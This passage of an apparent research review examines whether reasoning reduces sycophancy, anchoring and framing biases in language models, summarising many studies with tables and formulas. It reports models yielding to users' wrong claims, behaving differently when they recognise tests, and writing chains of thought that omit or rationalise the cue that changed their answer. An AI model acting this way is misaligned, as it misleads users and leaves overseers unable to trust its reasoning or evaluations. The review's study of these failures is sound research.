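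Developers report their own tests of sycophancy in system cards, the documents they publish with new models. In the June 2026 card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic describes sycophancy as "markedly improved" over Claude Sonnet 4.6, which gave in 40 to 51 per cent of the time in the image study. Anthropic also reports a slight increase in "wet blanket" replies, which are too discouraging, dismissive or moralising. A model can also err in this direction, by yielding too little, which Samuelson and Church would call intellectual arrogance.

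Older scores for OpenAI's models suggest that reasoning accounts for only a small part of such improvements. OpenAI withdrew a version of GPT-4o in April 2025 after users complained that it agreed with them too readily. Wizwand's *Sycophancy Evaluation on Offline Evaluation Set* lists scores on one set of sycophancy tests, where lower is better: 14.5 for GPT-4o, 5.2 for the main version of GPT-5 and 4 for its "thinking" version. Most of the drop thus came with the change from GPT-4o to GPT-5. The two versions of GPT-5 may differ in more than how much they reason, so even the small gap between them may not be an effect of reasoning.

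Scores for the newest models are harder to interpret because these models often recognise tests. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) cites the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, which is the same underlying model as Fable 5.2. A reviewing model judged that awareness of being tested had shaped one of Mythos 5.2's choices in 43 per cent of the transcripts from an automated audit, compared with 32 to 36 per cent for three earlier models. cheema objects that the card gives little indication of how this awareness changes the model's behaviour. A model might recognise a test when a professor recommends an obviously wrong answer, so it may resist the professor but still give way to a real user who is mistaken.

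## Whether reasoning reduces anchoring and framing effects

Anchoring and framing test whether reasoning protects a judgment more cleanly than sycophancy does, because a model that changes its answer to match a user's opinion may be deferring sensibly to someone who knows something. A number from a slot machine gives a model no good reason to shift an estimate, and neither does presenting the same odds as a chance of failure instead of a chance of success give it a reason to change its advice. Kraishan (2026), in *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, asked models the same questions with different limits on how much they could reason, which is roughly what a fair test of the argument from effortful correction requires. The models' bias did not reliably fall as they reasoned more, although the limits often failed to change how much they reasoned. In other experiments, reasoning has helped with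 some framing problems, mainly those that a model can settle by calculation.

### An experiment with four reasoning limits

Kraishan took the questions from the benchmark in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues, 2024). Malberg and colleagues wrote a pair of templates for each of 30 biases and had GPT-4o fill in the details for 200 management decisions, which gave 30,000 tests. In one anchoring test, a marketing manager chooses how much of a budget to spend on promoting a service on social media, from eleven options between 0 and 100 per cent. The version with the cue first asks whether the manager intends to allocate more than 87 per cent. Malberg and colleagues found all 30 biases in at least some of the 20 models they tested. They let the models reason freely before choosing, so some written reasoning is evidently not enough to remove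 these biases, but they did not compare the results with those from immediate answers.

Kraishan used five tests for each of six biases. Besides anchoring and framing, these were:

- loss aversion, or giving losses more weight than equal gains
- escalation of commitment, or persisting with a failing plan because of what one has already put into it
- availability, the mental shortcut described earlier
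- confirmation bias, or favouring evidence for what one already believes.

Kraishan tested seven models from four families, comparing Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.1 with and without thinking, DeepSeek-R1 with the non-reasoning DeepSeek-V3, and the thinking version of Qwen3 with its ordinary version. The reasoning models ran with limits of 0, 1,024, 4,096 and 8,192 reasoning tokens. Each model answered each version of a question ten times at each setting, for a total of 12,350 calls.

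Let *m*₁ be a model's average answer with the cue, *m*₀ its average answer without it, and *n* the number of options on the scale. The bias score is

*s* = *k*(*m*₁ − *m*₀) / (*n* − 1),

where *k* is +1 or −1, whichever makes a positive score mean that the model moved in the direction the bias would push a person. Suppose that a model's average answer on an 11-point scale moves from 4.0 to 5.6, towards the anchor. The score is then 1.6/10 = 0.16. In the marketing example, where the options are 10 percentage points apart, the model would be spending another 16 per cent of the budget on social media because of the number in the question. Kraishan also analysed the size of the score without its sign, |*s*|, so that positive and negative scores could not cancel out.

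### Reasoning models compared with their siblings

The reasoning models were no less biased than the non-reasoning models from the same family. GPT-5.1's average |*s*| was 0.299 with thinking on and 0.243 with it off, and the two Qwen3 models scored 0.301 and 0.287. Across the four families, the reasoning models' average was 0.031 higher. If reasoning made no difference, a gap at least this large would appear about 16 per cent of the time (*p* = .157), so this is not good evidence that reasoning makes bias worse.

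Kraishan recorded how many reasoning tokens the models produced, to see whether bias fell as they reasoned for longer. The table gives the average per call.

| Model | Ceiling 0 | Ceiling 1,024 | Ceiling 4,096 | Ceiling 8,192 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0 | 437 | 575 | 620 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0 | 116 | 118 | 118 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1,188 | 1,555 | 1,605 | 1,617 |
| Qwen3 | 1,074 | 1,321 | 1,440 | 1,436 |

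Only Claude stayed within the ceiling and reasoned more as it rose, though it never came close to the higher limits. The service that passed on the requests turned GPT-5.1's three positive ceilings into effectively one setting. The ceiling did not limit DeepSeek-R1 or Qwen3, which reasoned even when it was zero, so Kraishan left out their answers at that setting. Kraishan then compared each model's bias with the number of tokens it produced, and no model's |*s*| reliably fell as that number grew.

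### Effects in the opposite direction from people's

Anchoring was the only bias that went in the same direction as it does in humans. The table gives the average score for each bias across all models and reasoning limits.

| Bias | Average score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Anchoring | +0.163 | +0.111 to +0.215 |
| Framing | −0.336 | −0.403 to −0.245 |
| Loss aversion | −0.586 | −0.914 to +0.031 |
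| Confirmation bias | −0.139 | −0.249 to −0.043 |
| Escalation of commitment | −0.070 | −0.119 to −0.031 |
| Availability | −0.035 | −0.068 to +0.005 |

Only the anchoring and framing results were statistically reliable after correction for the number of tests. All seven models shifted their answers towards the anchor and responded to framing in the opposite way from people.

A model is still unreliable if its framing effect runs in the opposite direction from the human one. A score of −0.336 means that a change of wording moved the average answer by about a third of the length of the scale, so a manager who asked the question both ways would get conflicting advice. An auditor who looked only for human-like framing effects would wrongly conclude that these models were immune.

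Overcorrecting for a bias can reverse its effect. Kraishan suggests that training models on people's preferences may have done something like this. Reasoning may add to it, since the average signed scores of Claude and GPT-5.1 moved slightly further from the human direction as they reasoned more. But the non-reasoning models showed the same reversals, so reasoning cannot be the main cause.

Scoring may also explain part of the reversals. Some questions list the answer options in reverse order in one of the two versions, and the analysis has to undo this. A mistake at that step would produce large negative scores in every model, even if no model had changed its answer. Kraishan followed the benchmark's instructions, but Malberg and colleagues had used the same tests and reported biases in the same direction as people's, so someone should check the framing questions by hand. Kraishan notes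 other differences that might explain the disagreement, including newer models and ten answers per question instead of one.

Also, if Kraishan's explanation of this reversal is right, the loss aversion score does not measure a situational bias. Kraishan says that a model concerned only with its average payoff would produce the reversal. Such a model should give the same answer to two versions of a question that contain the same relevant information, so under this explanation the two versions must differ in something relevant. Loss aversion accounts for about a third of the average |*s*|, so this affects the overall comparison too.

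### What the null result rules out

The pooled comparison is good evidence against a large overall benefit on these 30 questions. The 95 per cent interval for the difference runs from a fall of 0.010 to a rise of 0.074. If reasoning had removed 60 per cent of the bias, as in the earlier example, |*s*| would have fallen by about 0.16, which is far outside the interval.

The evidence about anchoring alone is much weaker. Anchoring contributes only about a tenth of the average |*s*|, so if reasoning had halved it, that average would have fallen by just 0.014, which a small rise in another bias could easily have hidden. With five questions per bias, the separate test for anchoring could also have missed a useful improvement. The thinking version of Qwen3 had the lowest anchoring score in the experiment, +0.11, and Claude without thinking had the highest, +0.20, but these models come from different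 families, so the gap may have nothing to do with reasoning.

The experiment also provides little evidence about the effect of reasoning length. For GPT-5.1, it compares only no reasoning with a short paragraph of reasoning. Between the lowest positive ceiling and the highest, DeepSeek-R1's reasoning grew by 4 per cent and Qwen3's by 9 per cent, which left almost no chance of detecting an effect. One of Kraishan's two methods estimates that Qwen3's |*s*| fell by 0.066, more than a fifth of its average, with each doubling of its reasoning, but the estimate is so uncertain that the true effect could be zero. The other method gives a slight rise. Only Claude's reasoning varied widely in length, from none to about 600 tokens, and its |*s*| stayed roughly flat.

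### Framing problems that a model can calculate

Knipper, Knipper and colleagues (2025), in *The Bias is in the Details*, reached a more favourable conclusion about framing. They tested 45 models on eight biases, using 220 scenario templates they wrote with psychologists. In one framing example, a patient chooses between a surgeon with an 11 per cent mortality rate and one with an 83 per cent success rate. Choosing the second counts as biased, because the first surgeon's success rate is 89 per cent.

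The score is the share of replies that do not show the bias, so higher is better. The table pairs reasoning models with non-reasoning models of the same size and family. The models with "R1" in their names are smaller Qwen and Llama models that DeepSeek trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1.

| Non-reasoning model | Reasoning model | Framing, without and with | Anchoring, without and with |
|---|---|---|---|
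| Qwen2.5-32B | QwQ-32B | 0.602, 0.818 | 0.723, 0.776 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | R1-Qwen-32B | 0.602, 0.865 | 0.723, 0.728 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | R1-Qwen-14B | 0.365, 0.826 | 0.703, 0.690 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | R1-Llama-8B | 0.415, 0.705 | 0.542, 0.551 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | R1-Llama-70B | 0.697, 0.717 | 0.650, 0.624 |

Four of the five reasoning models did much better on framing, but none did much better on anchoring. Knipper and colleagues conclude that reasoning models have an advantage only on framing. That is a little too strong, because QwQ-32B also beat Qwen2.5-32B on representativeness (the tendency to judge by stereotypes) by 0.186, nearly as much as it gained on framing.

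These results fit Nagel's account better than a general claim that reflection removes bias. In the surgeon example, once a model subtracts 11 from 100, it has the answer and the wording no longer matters. When a model has to estimate something it does not know, no similar step removes the anchor's effect.

Knipper and colleagues' scoring makes their results less directly comparable with Kraishan's. They counted biased answers instead of comparing each answer with one given without the cue, so a model that moved in the opposite direction from people would look resistant. They also identified each answer from the words in the reply and the tone of the surrounding text, and counted replies unrelated to the options as unbiased. A long chain-of-thought that mentions every option could be harder to score this way than a short reply.

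Models can also solve simple gambles by calculation. Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, gave 20 models choices between options such as a 70 per cent chance of $100 and a smaller but more likely prize. Anyone who maximises the average payoff should reverse their choice when all the winnings become losses of the same size. Reasoning models such as GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro came close to doing so, and the order of the options hardly affected them. Conversational models were highly sensitive to the order and to whether the outcomes were framed as gains or losses. Ge and colleagues found the same difference between ordinary and reasoning versions of open models, including Qwen3-30B.

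Ge and colleagues used only three basic pairs of gambles, and their test differs from the disease problem, in which the outcomes stay the same and only the description changes. Even so, *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models* (2026) left reasoning models out of its framing study because Ge and colleagues had found them largely insensitive.

### Framing when calculation does not settle the answer

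Framing affects reasoning models much more when they give advice. In *Same Probabilities, Different Advice*, Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026) wrote 240 scenarios about medical, financial, career and legal decisions. They described the same odds in different ways, such as a 60 per cent chance of a good outcome or a 40 per cent chance of not achieving it, and asked the models whether to go ahead. Across seven models, the wording changed the recommendation in 32.4 per cent of cases. The figure was 32.6 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which Ge and colleagues had found insensitive to framing, and 33.4 per cent for GPT-5.

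Almost all of these changes were to or from "uncertain", and only about 2 per cent were direct reversals between yes and no. Zhang and colleagues did not test the same model with reasoning on and off, so reasoning may still have helped, but it clearly did not make these models immune. A model can easily work out that a 40 per cent chance of failure is a 60 per cent chance of success, but it must still judge whether 60 per cent is good enough.

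Payne (2025), in *An analysis of AI Decision under Risk*, did make the comparison, using Claude Sonnet 4. In each story, the model chose between a safe option, a moderate risk and a high risk, all with the same average payoff. Some versions of the story were about securing a gain and others about avoiding a loss. Payne scored the options 0, 1 and 2, then subtracted the average score in the gain version from the average in the loss version. A positive difference means the model took more risks when facing a loss, as people tend to do.

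| Scenario | Thinking off | Thinking on |
|---|---|---|
| Business merger | +0.080 | −0.240 |
| Career change | −0.560 | −0.600 |
| Championship match | +1.800 | +1.680 |
| Maritime crisis | +0.440 | +0.404 |
| Border dispute | +0.640 | +0.562 |
| Trade route | +0.080 | +0.080 |
| Border dispute, in French | +0.400 | +0.447 |

The average absolute effect is 0.57 both with and without thinking. Thinking slightly reduced some effects, slightly increased others and reversed the one for the merger. All five models Payne tested also showed a reversed effect in the career scenario, which suggests that such reversals do not come only from the benchmark Kraishan used.

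The largest effect, in the championship story, may not be a bias. With two minutes left, the team is level in the gain version and 15 points behind in the loss version. A coach whose team is losing has good reason to take risks, even if each tactic has the same average payoff. When Payne gave GPT-4o and the reasoning model o3 the choices in purely mathematical form, the framing effect disappeared. In the stories, however, models that calculated the average payoffs were about as susceptible to framing as those that did not.

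### Anchors in estimates and negotiations

The evidence that reasoning reduces anchoring is patchy. In *Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data*, Huang, Bie and colleagues (2025) used 60 questions in which the model first had to say whether a quantity was above or below a given number, and 40 that began with an unrelated number. One of the 40 begins with a slot machine stopping on 114, followed by a question about how much a pelican weighs.

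In tests by Huang and colleagues, the two reasoning models had the lowest overall rates of anchoring, with clear effects on 22 per cent of the questions for Qwen3 and 25 per cent for DeepSeek-R1. GPT-4o had the next lowest rate, at 27.3 per cent. But when the anchor was an unrelated number, DeepSeek-R1 was anchored on 15 per cent of the questions and GPT-4o on 12.8 per cent, a difference of about one question. The study did not include matched pairs of reasoning and non-reasoning models, so the reasoning models might have done well for other reasons, such as knowing more of the answers.

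*How Does Cognitive Bias Affect Large Language Models?* (Takenami, Huang and colleagues, 2025) studied anchoring in negotiations over second-hand goods and other items from an online marketplace. In some negotiations, the researchers told the model playing the seller to open with a price above its target. They scored each deal for the buyer, with 1 at the buyer's target price and 0 at the highest price the buyer should accept. The table shows how much the high opening price lowered the buyer's average score.

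| Buyer | No warning | Warned about the tactic |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.38 | 0.32 |
| o1 (reasoning) | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.41 | 0.20 |
| QwQ-32B (reasoning) | 0.26 | 0.00 |

QwQ-32B, built from Qwen2.5, lost less than Qwen2.5 with or without a warning. But o1 did no better than GPT-4o until the researchers warned it. Similarly, Stanovich and West found that more able people did better mainly when told to consider other views. It seems that o1 could correct for the high price but did not recognise by itself that it needed to. The comparison is imperfect because the buyer also learned from the warning that the seller would accept less.

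Results for prompted chain-of-thought are less encouraging. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (Jhang, 2026) cites a study by Lou and Sun in which the stronger GPT models remained anchored whether they were told to reason step by step or to ignore the anchor.

### How reasoning can add a bias

The earlier formula assumed that reasoning only removes bias. Suppose instead that a cue changes the immediate answer on a share *b* of questions. Let *d* be the probability that reasoning removes such a change, and *c* the probability that it introduces one on a question where there was none. The share of questions affected after reasoning is then

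*B* = (1 − *d*)*b* + *c*(1 − *b*).

If *b* is 20 per cent, *d* is 60 per cent and *c* is 15 per cent, reasoning corrects 12 answers out of 100 and spoils another 12. The number of biased answers stays at 20, even though reasoning changed 24 answers. A flat average like Kraishan's is therefore compatible with reasoning that often corrects a bias.

Pan, Daly and colleagues (2026), in *Does Thinking Help Fairness?*, turned thinking on and off in three reasoning models of about 32 billion parameters. The models made decisions about people from three datasets, on income, reoffending and credit, and the researchers checked whether a decision changed when they altered only a protected characteristic. Thinking removed some of these changes but created others, and the models were almost completely confident in the new biased decisions.

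*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) reports that prompted reasoning had a mostly harmful effect in a test of small models. When the models had to explain their reasoning before choosing, the estimated effect of an option's position on their choice rose from 0.17 to 2.63 for Llama 3.1 8B, from 0.38 to 1.52 for Ministral 3 8B, and from 0.72 to 2.13 for Gemma 2 9B. For Qwen3 8B it went from 0.31 to −1.14, so the preference became stronger and changed direction. Reasoning also made the models' choices less random in general, which may account for part of the increase. Ge and colleagues found that option order hardly affected models trained extensively in reasoning, so the harm may be limited to small models that reason only when prompted.

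Longer reasoning can also strengthen a model's first guess. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025) gives an example in which gpt-oss-20b declined to answer a factual question when it reasoned briefly. When it reasoned for longer, it went from "maybe in 2005" to "I am fairly sure it's 2005", which was wrong. The researchers found that the model sometimes made up details to support its first idea. The model produced the date itself, so this is not anchoring in the usual sense, but a model that treated an anchor the same way would become more confident in it as it reasoned.

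### Whether more reasoning means less bias

Reasoning before answering has reduced framing effects in problems where a calculation decides the answer, but it has not consistently reduced bias elsewhere. Claude Sonnet 4 was about as susceptible to framing in Payne's stories with thinking as without it, and anchoring fell clearly in only some of the matched comparisons. This pattern suggests that reasoning helps by giving models a better way to work out the answer, and that it does not give them a general ability to notice irrelevant influences.

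The prediction that bias keeps falling as reasoning gets longer has even less support. Claude's bias did not fall in Kraishan's experiment, and Ge and colleagues found that conversational models often chose less rationally when asked for a mathematical explanation than when asked for a single sentence. But the researchers did not control whether the explanation came before or after the choice, and on Nagel's account that order could matter a lot.

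Nobody has yet refuted the prediction about length. Kraishan's experiment had no ordinary questions on which longer reasoning could have shown a benefit, so GPT-5.1, which used fewer than 120 tokens of reasoning, may have reasoned too little to benefit. The matched comparisons also all involve models from 2025 or earlier. A better experiment would use current models, dozens of questions for each bias and a method that actually controls how long a model reasons.

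## Whether written reasoning corrects a bias or justifies it

Language models' written reasoning often omits the cue that changed their answer. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) traces this finding to a 2023 study by Miles Turpin and colleagues. They added biasing features to prompts, such as a pattern in the positions of the correct answers to sample questions, or a supposed expert's preferred answer. These features changed the models' answers, but the models did not mention them in their explanations.

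These explanations resemble the reasons that Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers gave for choosing between identical stockings. But a chain-of-thought that leaves out the user's opinion is not necessarily a rationalization, because the model may have corrected the bias by working through the problem without regard to that opinion. To tell the difference, researchers need to know what the model would have answered without the opinion and, ideally, without the reasoning.

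### How often models acknowledge the cue

In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues tested two reasoning models on multiple-choice questions that came with a hint pointing to one option. When the hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's chain of thought acknowledged the hint in 25 per cent of cases and DeepSeek-R1's in 39 per cent. Chains that left the hint out tended to be longer than those that acknowledged it.

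Young repeated the experiment on 12 open-weight reasoning models, whose trained networks are published by their developers. Each of 498 questions appeared with six hints, all pointing to the same wrong answer. The hints changed the models' answers to that wrong answer 20 to 45 per cent of the time, depending on the model. Overall, the models acknowledged the hint in 69.7 per cent of these cases. The rate ranged from 39.7 per cent for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. The table gives the rates for the five hints that consisted of added text.

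| Hint | Acknowledged |
|---|---|
| The model chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes this is the answer | 53.9% |
| Data attached to the question list this as the answer | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% |
| Someone obtained this answer from the key without permission | 79.4% |

Models were least likely to acknowledge the two social influences, an expert's opinion and their own supposed earlier answer.

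The figures depend heavily on the method of judging. Those in the table come from Claude Sonnet 4, which judged whether each chain relied on the hint. Young also used a method that first searched for telltale phrases, such as a mention of what the professor believed, and sent only unclear cases to a panel of models. For the professor's hint, this method gave 97.3 per cent instead of 53.9. Presumably nearly all the chains mentioned the professor, but many did not give the professor's view as a reason for the answer.

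Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, tested 30 models, including Claude Fable 5 and the GPT-5.6 models, with Chen and colleagues' hints. Several of Anthropic's system cards had reported that its recent models no longer followed such hints often enough for the test to work. In Redwood Research's test, all 30 models still followed wrong hints some of the time. The GPT-5.6 models did so relatively often and rarely acknowledged it. However, the newest closed models show only a summary of their reasoning, so a hint could be mentioned in the chain but not in the summary. The measured rate of acknowledgement also depended on which model was the judge. It was significantly lower when Claude 3 Opus judged DeepSeek-R1's chains than when Claude Opus 4.8 judged the same chains.

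People who see only the final answer are much less likely to find out about the hint. In a rough keyword search, Young found references to it in about 87.5 per cent of the chains of thought but only 28.6 per cent of the final answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93 per cent and zero. Young suggests that models suppress mentions of the hint, but the prompt told them to select one answer and did not ask what had influenced them.

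In practice, a cue may also be less obvious than a sentence naming the answer. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, gave 15 open-weight models open-ended questions, such as how a county board should vote on resettling Afghan refugees. The models also saw evidence of the user's political or other preferences, either as a plain summary or as raw material such as emails and browsing history. This evidence appeared either in the user's message or in the output of a software tool.

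Gema and colleagues counted only chains that stated an intention to tailor the answer to the user's preference. Mentioning the preference was not enough, because a chain can mention that the user is conservative and then argue for a conservative position without connecting the two. Among answers that matched the user's preference, such statements were less common in all 15 models when evidence of the preference came from a tool output rather than a user message. They were also less common when the model had to infer the preference from raw material. Instructing the models to explain how each source had shaped the answer did not reliably help. It narrowed the gap between tool outputs and user messages in seven models and widened it in four.

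GPT-OSS-120B followed a preference without stating its intention 5 to 12 percentage points less often at high reasoning effort than at medium. DeepSeek V4 Pro showed no detectable change between its two reasoning settings.

### What a net improvement can hide

To tell whether reasoning made an answer better or worse, researchers have to compare each model's answers to the same questions with and without reasoning, because rates of acknowledgement do not show this. Even then, the average difference can be misleading.

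Suppose a user suggests a wrong answer to each of 100 questions. A model gives the suggested answer to 50 of them when it answers immediately and to 20 when it reasons first. Reasoning reduced the number of biased answers by 30, but it may have done so by correcting 35 and causing 5 that the model would have avoided by answering immediately.

Feng and colleagues showed this by sorting questions into four types. Sycophancy is persistent if the model yields both with and without reasoning, corrected if it yields only without reasoning, and induced if it yields only with reasoning. The model never yields on the remaining questions. In the invented case, the four counts are 15, 35, 5 and 45. The table gives some of the real counts. Its first three rows cover questions with a right answer, and the last covers questions without an agreed answer.

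| Model and cue | Persistent | Corrected | Induced | Never | Yielded, direct | Yielded, reasoning first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B, professor | 227 | 638 | 11 | 290 | 74% | 20% |
| GPT-3.5, user | 147 | 170 | 88 | 885 | 25% | 18% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, user | 113 | 49 | 159 | 2,075 | 7% | 11% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, user | 635 | 315 | 278 | 1,147 | 40% | 38% |

Reasoning reduced Qwen-2.5-7B's sycophancy and induced very few new cases. It also reduced GPT-3.5's sycophancy on average, but induced about one new case for every two it corrected. Llama-3.1-8B's overall rate stayed about the same, even though reasoning changed whether the model was sycophantic on 593 questions, a quarter of the total.

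The counts also help explain why reasoning made Claude 3.5 Sonnet more sycophantic. Reasoning corrected 30 per cent of its biased answers and made only 7 per cent of the unbiased ones biased. But the model had rarely yielded to the user to begin with, so it had about 14 times as many unbiased answers as biased ones. A model that seldom yields can therefore become more sycophantic even if reasoning rarely biases an answer. This did not happen to o3-mini, a reasoning model that yielded even more rarely on questions with a right answer. Its written reasoning corrected 60 sycophantic answers and induced 13.

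Some of these shifts may have little to do with the cue, particularly on questions without an agreed answer, where reasoning alone can change which option a model picks.

### What the chains contain

Feng and colleagues also examined the chains from three open-weight models, Qwen-2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B. GPT-4o sorted the chains from corrected cases into those that commented on the suggestion, those that gave the suggested option more attention than usual without mentioning the suggestion, and those that did neither. The last group was the largest for both cues and both kinds of question. The models were more likely to disagree openly with the professor than with the user.

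In most of the corrections, therefore, the models seem to have worked through the question and arrived at a different answer, as Nagel's account would predict. Roberts and West's self-vigilant thinker knows that she is prone to an error and watches for it, but the chains provide little evidence that the models noticed a bias and set out to correct it. The network may still have registered the suggestion in a way the text does not show.

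Three doctoral students described what had gone wrong in 200 of the chains where the model gave in to a suggestion. GPT-4o condensed their descriptions into a few categories and then labelled the rest. On questions with a right answer, the most common pattern was an abrupt switch, in which the reasoning supported a different answer, or none, but the model gave the suggested one. Calculation errors and invented facts were less common.

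In one example, Qwen-2.5-7B had to add up *x*² + *y*² over all pairs of real numbers for which *x* + *y* = 2 and *x*⁵ + *y*⁵ = 82. The answer is 12, but the user suggested 12.5. The model made several algebra mistakes, decided that *x* and *y* were both 1, and arrived at 2. This was not one of the options, and the model chose 12.5. Feng and colleagues class this as a calculation error, but the faulty calculation does not lead to 12.5. The model may have fallen back on the user's answer because its own was not an option. In that position, giving some weight to the user's opinion is not obviously unreasonable.

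On questions without an agreed answer, the models mostly gave one-sided arguments. In one dilemma, a novelist feels guilty because he enjoys writing torture scenes that are crucial to his book. When the user favoured stopping, Qwen-2.5-7B listed concerns about ethics, the writer's mental health and the effect on readers. It barely considered why he might continue, and concluded that he should stop.

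Feng and colleagues describe such justifications as deceptive and conclude that reasoning masks sycophancy. This fits the one-sided arguments better than the abrupt switches. Readers can see that something is wrong when a chain derives 2 and then chooses 12.5, but they have no right answer to check the advice to the novelist against. It is unclear how often these models argue one-sidedly when nobody has expressed an opinion, because the researchers did not label chains written without a suggestion in the same way. Style does little to help readers detect either problem, since chains written with and without a suggestion were similar in length, vocabulary, sentence structure and tone.

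Unfaithful reasoning seems to be hardest to detect where it is most common. *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* (Angdembay, Aryal and Rahimi, 2026) analysed 1,303 chains that human annotators had labelled as faithful or unfaithful. The annotators had judged 45 per cent of the chains with wrong answers unfaithful, compared with 14 per cent of those with right answers.

Angdembay and colleagues then had GPT-4o-mini rate how unfaithful each chain seemed. They measured its success by AUC, the probability that it rates a randomly chosen unfaithful chain as more unfaithful than a randomly chosen faithful one. Guessing would give 50 per cent. GPT-4o-mini scored 83 per cent on chains with right answers but 68 per cent on chains with wrong ones.

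### How a model's leaning changes as it reasons

Feng and colleagues measured which answer the model favoured as each chain progressed, since the text does not show this. They divided the chain into ten equal parts, cut it off at successive points, and took the measurement after adding the words that introduce the final answer.

Their measure uses logits, the scores that a model gives to possible next tokens before it converts them into probabilities. Let *u* be the answer the model gives without a suggestion and *s* the sycophantic answer. The logit difference is

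Δ*L* = logit(*u*) − logit(*s*).

A positive value means the model favours its original answer, and a negative value means it favours the suggested one. Since the ratio of the two probabilities is e^Δ*L*, a difference of 2 means the original answer is about seven times as likely as the suggested one. The researchers also estimated the difference at earlier layers of the network, using a technique called the tuned lens, which translates the activity in those layers into predictions about the next token.

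The difference changed steadily during the reasoning, except when the models never yielded, where it stayed fairly stable. In corrected cases, the models leaned towards the suggested answer at first, then gradually moved back to their own. In induced cases, they gradually moved from their own answer towards the suggested one. In persistent cases, an initial leaning towards the suggestion grew stronger. Feng and colleagues conclude that sycophancy develops during the reasoning and is not fixed when the model reads the prompt.

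Part of this result follows from how the types were defined. In a corrected case, the model yields when it answers immediately but not after reasoning, so its leaning has to change direction at some point. The definitions do not require that change to be gradual, or the leaning to strengthen in persistent cases, so these two findings are more informative. The strengthening resembles the finding that people's attitudes became more extreme the longer they thought about something. But these results are averages over many chains, and individual chains may have changed more suddenly.

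The suggestion had already biased Qwen-2.5-7B towards the suggested answer before the model produced its first token. This bias was weaker when the prompt told the model to think step by step, even though it had not yet written any steps. Some of the apparent benefit of reasoning may therefore come from the instruction itself.

### Predicting the outcome before the reasoning begins

Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026), in *Catching rationalization in the act*, found that a model's internal activity can be used to predict whether a hint will change its answer. They tested Qwen3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-3-4B on multiple-choice questions, with hints pointing to each option in turn. Each hint came from an expert, an answer already attributed to the model, or data attached to the question.

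They called a response motivated if the model switched to the hinted option, resistant if it kept its original answer, and aligned if the hint matched the answer it would have given anyway. They excluded chains of thought that explicitly mentioned the hint, then trained probes on the remaining cases. Probes are classifiers that take a network's internal activations as input.

Before the model had written any reasoning, the probes could distinguish motivated cases from the rest with an AUC of 65 to 82 per cent. At that point, they separated motivated cases from aligned ones about as well as GPT-5-nano did with the complete chain of reasoning. Probes applied at the end of the reasoning did better than GPT-5-nano.

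Mirtaheri and Belkin suggest that the model may commit to an answer early and then write a justification for it. This seems to conflict with Feng and colleagues' conclusion that sycophancy develops during the reasoning, but an early leaning can be predictable and still change. Suppose a probe examines 100 prompts before the reasoning begins and marks 50 as likely to end in yielding. The model then yields on 35 of those 50 and on 10 of the other 50. The AUC is about 75 per cent, in the middle of the range that Mirtaheri and Belkin found, but the probe is wrong about 25 prompts. The AUC cannot show whether the reasoning changed the model's answer in those cases or the probe misread a decision the model had made at the start.

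Even a perfect prediction would not show that the reasoning had no effect. The keys pressed on a calculator are enough to predict its display, but the display still depends on the calculation. Models are also more likely to follow a hint on questions that are difficult for them, so a probe might predict that a hint will work by detecting uncertainty about the question, without detecting any decision.

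Another of Mirtaheri and Belkin's results fits the abrupt switches that Feng and colleagues found. They trained probes to identify which option the hint had named from the model's activations at different points in the chain. For Qwen3-8B on one set of questions with an expert's hint, a probe on a middle layer was 99 per cent accurate at the start of the reasoning. Its accuracy fell to near the chance level of 25 per cent midway through and rose to 95 per cent at the end. The model may have worked on the problem and then returned to the hint when it had to choose. However, the probes could also identify the hinted option at the end of chains in which the model did not choose it, so the activations can contain this information without it determining the answer.

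### Whether the answer depends on the reasoning

Islam and colleagues had other models judge both the chains of thought and the answers in their study of questions about images. They counted a chain as sycophantic if the model treated the user's wrong claim as a reason to rework its conclusions, instead of checking the claim against the image. Chains and answers nearly always received the same label. On average, their rates of sycophancy differed by only 1.4 percentage points when the user's pressure came with the question, and by 0.8 points when it came afterwards.

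By this measure, models rarely reasoned correctly and then gave the user's answer anyway, but abrupt switches were the most common pattern in Feng and colleagues' chains. The difference may be due to the models, since Islam and colleagues tested recent reasoning models and Feng and colleagues tested small models prompted to reason. The judges also scored each chain and its answer together, so a sycophantic answer may have made the reasoning look more sycophantic.

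The chains went wrong in different places on different tasks. On clock faces, the first sign of sycophancy was usually that the model's description of the image no longer matched the reading it had given without pressure. On the questions about racial stereotypes, the chain more often began by adopting the user's claim. These results are tentative because people agreed less about where a chain had gone wrong than about whether it had.

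Islam and colleagues then took questions on which a model had given in to all five kinds of pressure. They kept the user's message, replaced the model's reasoning with the correct chain it had written without pressure, and had it produce only the final answer. This restored the right answer in 79.2 per cent of cases on the mathematical figures, but in only 31.4 per cent on the pathology slides.

The experiment replaces the reasoning *z* in the chain-of-thought formula but leaves the cue in the prompt *x*, so any yielding that remains comes from the cue's direct effect on the answer. On the mathematical questions, yielding remained in at most about a fifth of the cases, which suggests that the pressure had mostly worked by changing the reasoning. On the pathology slides, it remained in more than two thirds.

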